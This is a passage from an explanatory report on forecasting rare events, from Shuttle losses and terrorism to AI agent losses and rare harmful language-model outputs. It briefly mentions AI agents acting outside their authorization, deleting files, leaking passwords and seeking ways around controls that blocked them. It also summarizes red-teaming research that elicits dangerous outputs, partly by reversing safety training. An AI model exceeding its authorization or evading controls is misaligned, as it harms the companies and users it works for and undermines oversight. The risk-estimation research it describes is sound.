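The 24 flights without a loss gave almost no help in deciding between the engineers' estimate and the managers', because the chance of such a run was 79% under the first and nearly 100% under the second. They also could not justify the managers' estimate. For the rule of three to give an upper bound of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take more than 800 years at one flight a day.

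The full record settles that dispute in the engineers' favor. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was 39% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were. Jeffreys' estimate is closer than Laplace's to the observed rate of 1.5%, but that doesn't show his formula is better, because two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any risk from about 0.2% to 5%, a range that includes both estimates.

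Feynman also describes evidence that a count of losses leaves out. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints. On one flight, it had eroded a seal a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning that nobody fully understood them. Under Laplace's rule, a flight with a damaged seal counts as a success like any other. A forecaster who also records near misses can at least see that a record without losses is less reassuring than it looks.

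The formulas also assume a constant risk, and the Shuttle's main engines show how much this can matter. They had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, mostly on test stands, with 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. If the rate had stayed constant, the chance of three or fewer of the 16 failures falling in the second half would have been about 1%, so the engines had almost certainly improved. Over a 500-second mission, the whole record gives a failure rate of 3.2% per engine and the second half gives 1.2%. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or 0.2% per engine per mission, not counting known faults that engineers had not fixed. Dropping early failures is reasonable if engineers have fixed their causes, but it leaves fewer cases and makes it easy to explain away the bad ones.

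### Kinds of event that have not happened yet

A failed booster seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Good and Turing's formula estimates how likely the next accident is to have a cause not seen in earlier ones. According to the National Academies proceedings, they needed the formula for their work on the German Enigma code, when they were trying to find where in a large book a password came from and each word had only a tiny chance of being the password.

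Suppose a company has a log of 40 mishaps with its AI agents. Fifteen were deleted files, ten unwanted purchases, six leaked passwords and four emails to the wrong person. The other five were each the only one of their kind. The formula estimates the chance that the next mishap will be of a new kind as 5/40, or 12.5%, because five of the 40 mishaps have no match among the other 39 and so would have been new if they had happened last.

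The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts its mishaps. It is 100% if every mishap gets its own category and zero if they all share one, so the company should choose the categories before counting. The formula estimates only how likely a new kind of mishap is, and a new kind may be harmless.

Two of the eight break-ins of 2026 involve a company that appears only once, Meta in one case and Google in the other, so the formula gives a 25% chance that the next break-in will involve a company not yet on the list. This is only a rough guide, because there are just eight cases and four of them come from one testing partner. But it would be a mistake to assume that the problem is confined to the four companies known to have had it.

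A related formula estimates rates for many places at once. Suppose that 10,000 cities had no terrorist attack last year, 400 had one and 100 had two. If each city's underlying rate stays the same, the expected number of attacks next year in a city that had none is 400/10,000, or 0.04. For a city that had one attack, it is 2 × 100/400, or 0.5. A single city with no attacks has too little data to estimate its rate, so the formula pools data from thousands of cities. Orlitsky's forecasts of terrorist attacks rely on having many cities to pool.

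Orlitsky warned that these methods fail in some competitive situations. Terrorists who learn which cities have extra guards can attack somewhere else. Criminals who misuse AI may adapt in the same way, as perhaps may agents that search for ways around controls that blocked them before. An insurer with thousands of clients that use agents could still try the formula on small losses, and would soon learn whether the estimates were accurate.

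### Taking the prior from similar cases

Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both start from a 50% chance, which is far too high for a Shuttle flight. A forecaster in 1986 could have done better with a figure in Feynman's appendix. NASA's range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two such rockets, so a rate of 1 in 100 per rocket gives about 1 in 50 per flight. If the forecaster treats this as one loss in 50 imaginary flights and adds the 24 real ones, the estimate is 1/74, or 1.4%.

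The match with the final 1.5% is partly luck, since boosters caused only one of the two losses. But any starting rate between 1 in 25 and 1 in 100 per flight would have given an estimate between 0.8% and 2%, which is closer than Laplace's 3.8%.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Tom Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known application of this idea to AI. Davidson set out to estimate the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

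Laplace's rule, counting from 1956, gives 20%. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/N, chosen from similar cases. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is then

1/(N + n/v),

where v, the number of "virtual successes", sets how fast the estimate falls. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 100, then 50 years of failure lower it to 1 in 150 when v is 1, but only to 1 in 105 when v is 10. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years.

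He used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | What it implies for the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field tried to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
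| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant. It rests on 11 successful projects with a median duration of 75 years, and he had to adjust for the failures that a list of successes leaves out. The conjectures had the best data but resembled AGI the least. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on 1 in 300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

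A low first-trial probability also makes the start date matter less. With Davidson's 1 in 300, counting from 1650 gives 2.3% and counting from 2000 gives 4.8%. With Laplace's 50%, counting from 1800 gives 7% and counting from 2000 gives 43%. This is because someone who already thinks the chance in any year is small learns little from a few more years without success.

Davidson also counted trials by exposure. The estimate rises to 8% if each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as a trial, and to 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system does. He averaged the three versions, put some weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave a range of 1% to 18%.

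### Objections, and how the forecast looks now

A forecaster using semi-informative priors can choose the first-trial probability by asking how long projects like AGI tend to take, since a probability of 1 in 300 amounts to an even chance of success within 299 years. The answer is still a guess, but about something people can understand. This weakens the objection, made in a reader's comment on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, that the method is useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a probability.

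The choice of reference classes is a more serious weakness. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), in the original version of that summary, notes that these choices greatly affect the result. Davidson accepts that a reasonable person could differ from his first-trial probabilities by a factor of three or more. When the trials are years, changing that probability from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 1.5%, and changing it to 1 in 100 raises the estimate to 8.9%. The range of 1% to 18% therefore reflects different opinions about the inputs and is not a statistical confidence interval.

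Another objection is that researchers build a technology in stages, so AGI was hardly possible in 1957 but might become likely later. Davidson tested models in which several parts all have to succeed. When he kept the chance of success within the first 100 years the same, the estimate for 2036 rose only from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%. The rise was small because his models did not include how many parts were still missing. Including that information could change an estimate much more. For example, if three independent parts were still missing after 64 years, Laplace's 20% would fall to 0.8%.

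The method deliberately ignores how good AI systems are and how fast they improve. Davidson acknowledged this and offered his estimate as a starting point to which people should add other evidence. No system had clearly met his definition of AGI by the end of 2026. Adding the years since 2021 to the version of the method that counts years lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, mostly because fewer years remain. Davidson had calculated that his overall estimate of 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Yet AI systems became far more capable over the same years, which most people would take as a reason to raise the estimate.

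His conservative scenario also assumes that the most expensive training run by 2036 will cost $100 million, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. Someone who counts trials by computing power would have to redo the calculation with many more trials, both past and future.

Davidson suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether its probabilities would have been well calibrated. Such a test would be more useful than adjusting the inputs further. Even without the test, the method seems better suited to events that come with little warning than to AGI, since people can measure how much AI systems improve from year to year.

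### A first number for the worked question

The worked question needs a prior too. CBS News' two examples from November 2026 suggest that failures of ordinary software cost outsiders $100 million fairly often. Suppose they do so about once a year, and suppose the forecaster guesses that agents acting outside their authorization would cause one in 20 of them at the 2026 level of use. The prior is then one event in 20 units of exposure. Adding the clean record of 1.875 units and forecasting 2 units for 2027, the gamma-Poisson model gives

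1 − (21.875/23.875) = 8.4%.

Starting the count in 2025 changes the estimate only to 8.5%. If use stayed at its 2026 level instead of doubling, the estimate would be 4.4%. The guess about agents' share matters more, since one event in 50 units gives 3.7% and one in 10 gives 14%.

So a forecaster might start from 8% and treat 4% to 14% as a reasonable range. This is far more useful than Laplace's range of 1.4% to 25%, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the prior. The clean record only lowered the estimated rate from one event in 20 units to one in about 22. The eight break-ins should be better evidence about the risk than the absence of a $100 million loss, provided the forecaster can estimate how much rarer large losses are than small ones.

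## Estimating large events from smaller ones

Smaller losses caused by AI agents may be common enough to count, even if none has reached $100 million. If their sizes follow a regular pattern, a forecaster can fit a curve to them and extend it to larger losses than anyone has seen, as seismologists do with earthquakes. This requires knowing how often losses exceed some modest size and how quickly they become rarer as size increases.

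### How fast large events become rare

No adult is twice as tall as the average, but one accident can easily cost a thousand times as much as a typical one. Statisticians say that such sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are far more common than under a normal distribution. The simplest model of a heavy tail is a power law. Above some minimum size m, the share of events larger than x is

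(x/m)^(−α),

where α is called the tail exponent. The lower the exponent, the more common large events are.

| Tail exponent | Events 10 times as large are rarer by | Events 100 times as large are rarer by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

An earthquake one point higher in magnitude releases about 32 times as much energy and is about ten times rarer, so the exponent for earthquake energy is about 0.67. Some papers report the exponent of the probability density instead, which is higher by one.

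A forecaster who doubts that the tail is a power law can use the peaks-over-threshold method. It keeps only the events above a threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. The share of these events that exceed the threshold by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail becomes a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula turns into an exponential, e^(−y/σ), and very large events almost never happen. If ξ is negative, no event can be larger than u − σ/ξ.

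This method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For almost any common distribution, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to a generalized Pareto distribution, much as averages of many measurements come close to a normal distribution. The theory gives no general rule for choosing the threshold, and the estimates depend heavily on the shape parameter. With ten events a year above $1 million and a scale of $1 million, a shape of 1 gives 0.1 events a year above $100 million, while a shape of 0.5 gives 0.004. A shape of −0.1 makes any loss above $11 million impossible.

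### An invented year of losses

In this invented example, agents acting outside their authorization caused ten losses of at least $1 million in one year. In millions of dollars, the losses were 1.05, 1.15, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 2.9, 4, 6.7 and 30.

The usual way to estimate the exponent is the Hill estimator,

α = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)],

where n is the number of events and x₁ to xₙ are their sizes. For an exact power law, this is the exponent that makes the observed sizes most probable. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) recommends this approach over the common practice of drawing a straight line through a histogram on logarithmic axes. Here the ten logarithms add up to 10, so the exponent is 1. Losses of $100 million are then 100 times rarer than losses of $1 million and happen 0.1 times a year, which makes the chance of at least one in a year about 9.5%.

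The standard error of the exponent is about α/√n, or 0.32 for ten events. This gives a 95% range of 0.38 to 1.62, which puts the rate of $100 million losses between 1.7 and 0.006 a year and the chance of one next year between 82% and 0.6%. Uncertainty about the number of $1 million losses matters much less, because the 95% interval for a count of ten is only about 5 to 18. *Linear Regression for Power Law Distribution Fitting* (2023) notes that a sample has to be quite large before the estimate is likely to be close to the true exponent. With 100 losses collected over ten years, the range for the rate would shrink to between 0.25 and 0.04 a year.

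The estimate also depends heavily on the largest loss. If the victim of the $30 million loss had kept it secret, the other nine losses would give an exponent of 1.37 and a rate of 0.017 a year, about a sixth of the original estimate. Victims have more reason to hide some losses than others, so a forecaster should find out how complete the record of the largest losses is.

The forecaster must also choose where the tail begins, which *A new tool to derive simultaneously exponent and extremes of power-law distributions* (2023) identifies as the main difficulty with Hill's method. The threshold has to be high enough to exclude ordinary events, which may follow a different pattern, but low enough to leave enough events to fit. The forecaster can try several thresholds and check whether the estimate changes. In the invented record, raising the threshold to $2 million leaves five losses and gives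 a rate of 0.11 a year, almost the same as before, but only because the losses were chosen to follow a power law closely.

### The chance of another 11 September

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used this approach to ask whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. Their database contained 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people by their count, and fitted curves to the rest. The largest remaining attack, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500. They calculated how likely a record of that length was to contain at least one attack as deadly as the one in New York.

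A power law with a tail exponent of 1.4 fitted the attacks that killed ten or more people, but a log-normal curve (in which the logarithm of the size is normally distributed) and a stretched exponential fitted about as well. These two curves eventually fall faster than a power law, so Clauset and Woodard reported a result for each of the three. To allow for chance in the data, they drew thousands of random samples from the list of attacks and refitted the curves to each one.

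| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail starts at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, start of tail estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

All four estimates are far from zero, so the paper makes a good case that the attack should not count as an outlier. The method was much less successful at producing a precise number, because curves that were nearly identical up to 500 deaths gave estimates that differed by a factor of three.

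How the attacks are grouped matters at least as much. When Clauset and Woodard fitted only international attacks, which made up 12% of the database and had a heavier tail, they estimated a 48% chance of at least one attack on that scale. If that is right, the chance for all attacks, which include international ones, must be at least 48%. When they fitted each weapon type separately and combined the results, they got 56%. The paper's headline range of 11% to 35% therefore leaves out a large source of uncertainty.

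They also forecast the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, about the level of 2007, the three types of curve gave 19% to 46%. With 400 a year the range was 4% to 12%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. No single attack that deadly appears to have occurred in that decade, but one decade is a weak test of such forecasts.

The calculation assumes that event sizes are independent and that the process producing them does not change. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects that history alone is a poor guide to rare events involving people. A forecaster in 1864 who relied on the record would have expected no US president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but three were. It also notes that terrorist attacks cluster, with one attack making others more likely. Clustering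 makes the number of attacks in the next decade harder to forecast, even if the distribution of their sizes stays the same.

### Why averages mislead

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme risks, has argued with several co-authors that if an insurer averages past losses instead of fitting a curve to them, the result is usually too low when the tail is heavy, because much of the true average comes from events too rare to be in the sample.

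For example, if losses start at $1 million and have an exponent of 1.2, the true average is $6 million. About 40% of that comes from losses above $100 million, which make up one loss in 250. A record of 50 losses has an 82% chance of containing none of these, and its average will then tend to be around $3.6 million. An insurer that based its premiums on that average would charge too little for years and have no reason to suspect it until a large loss occurred.

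Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo recommend estimating the tail first and calculating the average from it. When they did this for wars over the past two thousand years, with world population as an upper limit on deaths, the average they calculated was considerably higher than the average in the historical record.

A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite average. Real losses are limited by how much there is to lose, so their average depends on an upper limit that the record does not show. Insurers normally reduce their risk by selling many policies, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that this stops working when one loss can exceed all the others combined. Each new policy then adds more catastrophic risk than its premium covers.

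### Losses from cyber and AI incidents

Exponents this low are common in published loss data. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) applied the Hill estimator to a commercial database of cyber losses and found exponents typically below 0.5. Among the database's 110 cyber extortion cases, the average loss was dozens of times the median.

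A forecaster could not do the same for the eight break-ins of 2026, because public accounts mostly describe what the agents reached, not the resulting losses. AI incident databases don't help much either. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the severity scores in MIT's incident tracker as ordinal ratings, so an incident rated 4 is worse than one rated 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of the autonomous-vehicle incidents it examined were rated negligible or minor and only three were rated substantial, far too few to fit a tail.

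*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fitted curves to the severity of errors made by 21 language models. A stretched exponential fit best for 13 of the models, and a pure power law fit best for none. But severity was scored on a short scale with a fixed maximum, so we can't use these results to draw conclusions about dollar losses, which can keep growing.

It is hard to justify using the cyber exponent to estimate the number of AI incidents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) matches over 10,000 public cyber incidents to the kinds of loss that agents might cause, but deliberately does not estimate agents' claim rates from them. The exponent may also be changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that AI incidents seem to be falling per unit of use while the largest losses are rising. If so, a curve fitted to past losses would underestimate future large ones.

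The borrowed exponent can still help check the 8% estimate for the worked question, which amounts to about 0.09 events a year. At an exponent of 0.6 to 0.7, there should be 16 to 25 losses of at least $1 million for each one of at least $100 million. A forecaster who accepts both the 8% and this range of exponents should expect about 1.4 to 2.2 losses of at least $1 million in 2027. With an exponent of 1.2, the same 8% implies about 22. If victims disclose losses of that size, people will be able to check these predictions long before they can check the 8%.

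### From a small test to a billion queries

Developers of language models can get much better data than insurers, because they can run a model as often as they can afford. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to forecast failures in a large deployment from a small test. They measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful response, rather than recording only whether each response was harmful, because a query that the model refuses every time in the test can still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one.

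The researchers converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They found that the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare queries with such high scores are. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. If p is that minimum chance, −ln p falls by a quarter between the two groups, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the riskiest query in 10,000 has about a 1 in 180 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 50. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no query nearly as risky.

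Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores.

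The longest extrapolation in the paper covered about three orders of magnitude, while real deployments can involve billions of queries. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. That is a strong assumption, because people who want to misuse a model change their queries when the old ones fail.

Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure the inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made a less safe version of each model, counted its harmful responses, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. They also found that rewording a query without trying to bypass the model's safeguards could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a test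 needs many versions of each query.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates rare failure rates by gradually reversing a model's safety training until failures become common, measuring the rate there, and extrapolating back to the original model. Of the paper's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct testing. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. It requires access to the model before and after safety training, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models.

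OpenAI has tried to reduce the mismatch between tests and real use by replaying past conversations with a new model before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method correctly predicted whether a type of unwanted behavior would become more or less common in 92% of the cases where its rate changed by at least half. A baseline built from difficult prompts was correct in 54%. The hardest behavior to simulate was agents' use of tools, which depends on files and outside services. The worked question is also about tool use.

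### When the largest events have a different cause

All of these methods assume that large events are bigger versions of the small ones. An agent that deletes one company's database might cause a $1 million loss, but a $100 million loss might require a quite different cause, such as a fault in shared software that makes thousands of agents fail together. Data on deleted databases would then be nearly useless for forecasting the larger loss.

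Suppose ordinary agent failures cause ten losses a year of at least $1 million, with sizes that follow a power law with a tail exponent of 2, and a shared fault causes a loss of over $100 million once every 20 years on average. The true rate of losses over $100 million is then 0.051 a year. A ten-year record has a 61% chance of containing no shared fault, and a forecaster who fitted a power law to such a record would estimate a rate of about 0.001 a year, roughly a fiftieth of the true rate. The curve might fit the ordinary losses perfectly, so a good fit would not show that the estimate is accurate.

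Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found the same problem in language models. They applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make a model begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The method can fail badly when the test misses a rare, risky type of query that appears later. In one experiment, in which users try to extract a secret password, 0.32% of the prompts were of the most dangerous type. A test of 44 prompts would usually contain none of them, while a deployment of 891 would almost always contain at least one.

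Methods that estimate rare failures by making them more common can also miss a cause. A reader commenting on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* gives the example of a model that sometimes calls users "numbskull" and sometimes "buffoon". If a less safe version of the model says "numbskull" more often but not "buffoon", extrapolating from it underestimates the rate of insults.

Defenders of extrapolation can point to the terrorism data, where smaller attacks alone implied a substantial probability (11% to 35%) of an attack on the scale of 11 September. Clauset and Woodard take this as a sign that large and small attacks may come from the same underlying processes. The evidence is fairly weak, because a probability in that range is also compatible with a separate cause. Flying hijacked airliners into buildings was unlike most of the attacks in the database.

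A forecaster can also group events by cause and fit each group separately, but this leaves fewer events in each group and cannot help with a cause that has not appeared yet. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting method may not exist for such causes, because common inputs may contain too little information about rare ones. They propose changing the model instead, by training it so that its worst failures fall on the line extended from milder ones. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures much less likely. They worked with small models, and the training could only address the kinds of risky input that it included.

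Companies that use agents could do something similar by limiting how much money or how many systems any one agent can access. Extrapolating from small losses would then overestimate large ones, as long as the limits held and many agents did not fail at once.

The 8% estimate for the worked question partly avoids the objection that large failures can have different causes from small ones, because it starts from large failures of ordinary software rather than small failures of agents. It still depends on how closely agents resemble that software.

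## Forecasting from similar past cases

The 8% estimate for the worked question depends on an analogy between AI agents and ordinary software. People can recall similar past cases (analogs), or a computer can search a long record for them. Either way, a poor match makes the forecast unreliable, and good matches for rare outcomes are hard to find.

### How people misuse analogies

When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on Milford Haven, a British oil port they considered the most comparable site. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to prove it safe. In 1996 the tanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Green and Armstrong (2004) use this case in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* to illustrate a common mistake. They suspect that people stop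 looking for analogies once they find one that supports the forecast they already had in mind.

People can also know of good analogies and fail to use them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once asked a team writing a school curriculum how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. That member recalled that about 40% of such teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

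Green and Armstrong designed a procedure, called structured analogies, to make experts use what they know:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and lists its possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert, working alone, lists as many analogies as possible without yet considering how similar they are.
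4. The expert notes similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator turns the ratings into a forecast, using a rule chosen in advance.

It also helps to list the analogies before looking up their outcomes, since someone who knows the outcomes may leave out inconvenient cases. The last step is to derive the forecast from the analogies by a rule, which prevents the experts from adjusting it to suit their opinions. In one questionnaire, an expert forecasting a hostile takeover of a telephone company listed a bank takeover (rated 8 for similarity), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The rule was to adopt the outcome of the closest analogy. The bank takeover had succeeded at about the price offered, so the forecast was that the telephone company takeover would too.

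### Eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, each with three to six possible outcomes. They disguised most of the conflicts so that the experts would not recognise them.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists' sit-in | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports players' pay | 25% | 18% | 57% |
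| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Factory investment | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket deal | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **32%** | **46%** |

The published version of *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports that accuracy rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

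Most of the improvement from 32% to 46% comes from two conflicts, those over the dam and the sports players' pay. Without them, the average gain falls from 14 percentage points to 5. The 60% is based on only 23 forecasts, so even if these were independent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The experts also chose how many analogies to list, so those who listed more may simply have known more about the conflict.

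Experts with at least five years' experience in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest, so it may be better to choose experts by how many relevant cases they can recall than by their years in the field. Discussing the problem with others took longer and did not improve accuracy. In the 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the administrator's rule would have been right 45% of the time. Confidence was no guide to accuracy either. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a related study in which experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41%.

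Other tests of structured analogies have been less impressive. Nikolopoulos and colleagues found in 2015 that the method improved forecasts of special events by an average of 8.4% over unaided judgment. In *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies*, Savio and Nikolopoulos (2009) tested it with people of moderate expertise and concluded from their small samples that the test should be repeated with true experts. The method probably helps somewhat, but it is unlikely to double a forecaster's accuracy. It also takes little effort and leaves a written list of analogies that other people can criticise.

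Green got better results by having people act out the conflict. In his simulated interactions, students played the people involved and negotiated until they reached a decision, which became the forecast. These forecasts were right 62% of the time in eight conflicts, compared with about a third for game theorists and for experts using unaided judgment. This is probably because one person can't easily think through how several parties will react to each other. Role playing could help forecast how a government and an AI company would respond to a large accident. It would be much less useful for forecasting the accident itself, which depends on software as well as people's decisions.

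### Searching a record by computer

If there are thousands of past cases with measurements, a computer can choose the analogs. The forecaster first has to define similarity as a distance. A common choice is

d = √[((x₁ − y₁)/s₁)² + … + ((xₙ − yₙ)/sₙ)²],

where x₁ to xₙ are today's values of n features, y₁ to yₙ are their values on a past day, and s₁ to sₙ are their standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to compare features measured in different units. The forecaster then decides how many of the nearest cases, or neighbours, to use and how much weight to give each one. The forecast is the weighted average of what followed them.

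For example, someone might want to estimate the chance that a river will flood after 40 mm of rain when its level is already 2 metres. The standard deviations are 10 mm for rainfall and 0.5 metres for river level.

| Past day | Rain | River level | Distance | Weight (1/distance) | Flood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 mm | 2.0 m | 0.5 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 50 mm | 2.0 m | 1 | 1 | No |
| C | 40 mm | 1.0 m | 2 | 0.5 | No |
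| D | 10 mm | 0.5 m | 4.2 | 0.24 | No |

The three nearest days have a total weight of 3.5, of which 2 belongs to the day with a flood, so the estimate is 57%. Weighting the three days equally would give 33%, and using only the nearest day would give 100%. A forecast from few neighbours depends on luck, but adding many more brings in days that were not really similar. A forecaster with a long record can test different numbers of neighbours on past days and keep the one that worked best, but with four cases the choice is mostly a guess.

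### Why good matches are rare

In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily weather maps of the Northern Hemisphere for pairs that closely resembled each other. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

A longer record would not have helped much. The meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated in 1994 that it would take about 10³⁰ years of data (the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old) to find two weather patterns that matched across the hemisphere to within measurement error.

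The wait is so long because each independent feature that must match multiplies it. If a past day has a one-in-ten chance of matching today on each feature, its chance of matching on all n independent features is one in 10ⁿ.

| Features that must match | Average wait for a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days |
| 3 | 2.7 years |
| 6 | 2,700 years |
| 33 | 3 × 10³⁰ years |

In this simplified example, 33 features are enough to reach van den Dool's figure. Accepting a looser match shortens the wait, but the two patterns then diverge sooner, so the analog is useful for less time.

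People who compare technologies have the same problem, with far fewer cases. Suppose a forecaster has a list of 100 past technologies and wants one that shares seven independent features with AI agents, each found in half the list. On average, fewer than one technology will match on all seven. Adding criteria soon leaves nothing to compare, even if it seems more rigorous. The forecaster has to decide which two or three features affect the outcome and accept differences in the rest.

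### Making do with partial matches

Meteorologists have found several ways to use analogs without needing a perfect match. The simplest is to match only a small region. Van den Dool noted that 10 to 100 years of data can contain good analogs over a small area, or for two or three main features of a larger pattern.

He also proposed constructed analogs, which combine several past patterns to imitate the present one. If today's pressure map closely resembles 60% of one old map plus 40% of another, the forecast is 60% of the weather that followed the first plus 40% of the weather that followed the second. He found that constructed analogs were clearly better than natural ones for at least one task, working out surface weather in the United States from air pressure patterns higher up. The method depends on effects adding up in proportion, so it suits temperature better than accidents such as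 plane crashes, which can't sensibly be combined by percentage.

An analog ensemble starts from a weather model's forecast. If the model predicts strong westerly winds at an airport tomorrow, the forecaster finds past days for which it made a similar prediction and looks up the winds observed on those days. The spread of those observations shows how uncertain the forecast is. If the model usually predicts winds that are too weak at that airport, the observations correct for that too. But if it predicts the strongest wind in the airport's history, every past observation will be weaker, and the ensemble will probably be too low.

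Researchers can also look for past cases that followed a similar pattern over time. In 2022, the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux searched earlier armed conflicts for sequences of monthly deaths that resembled the recent months of a current conflict. He used pattern-recognition methods that can match a slow escalation to a faster one of the same shape. His forecasts of monthly deaths had lower squared errors than the benchmark in a forecasting competition. However, squared error depends heavily on a few very violent months, so this result does not show how well the method predicts the start of a war in a peaceful country.

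Applying shape matching to AI break-ins would be premature. The monthly counts depend on when companies searched their records, so the method would probably match the pattern of disclosures instead of break-ins.

### Storms stronger than any in the record

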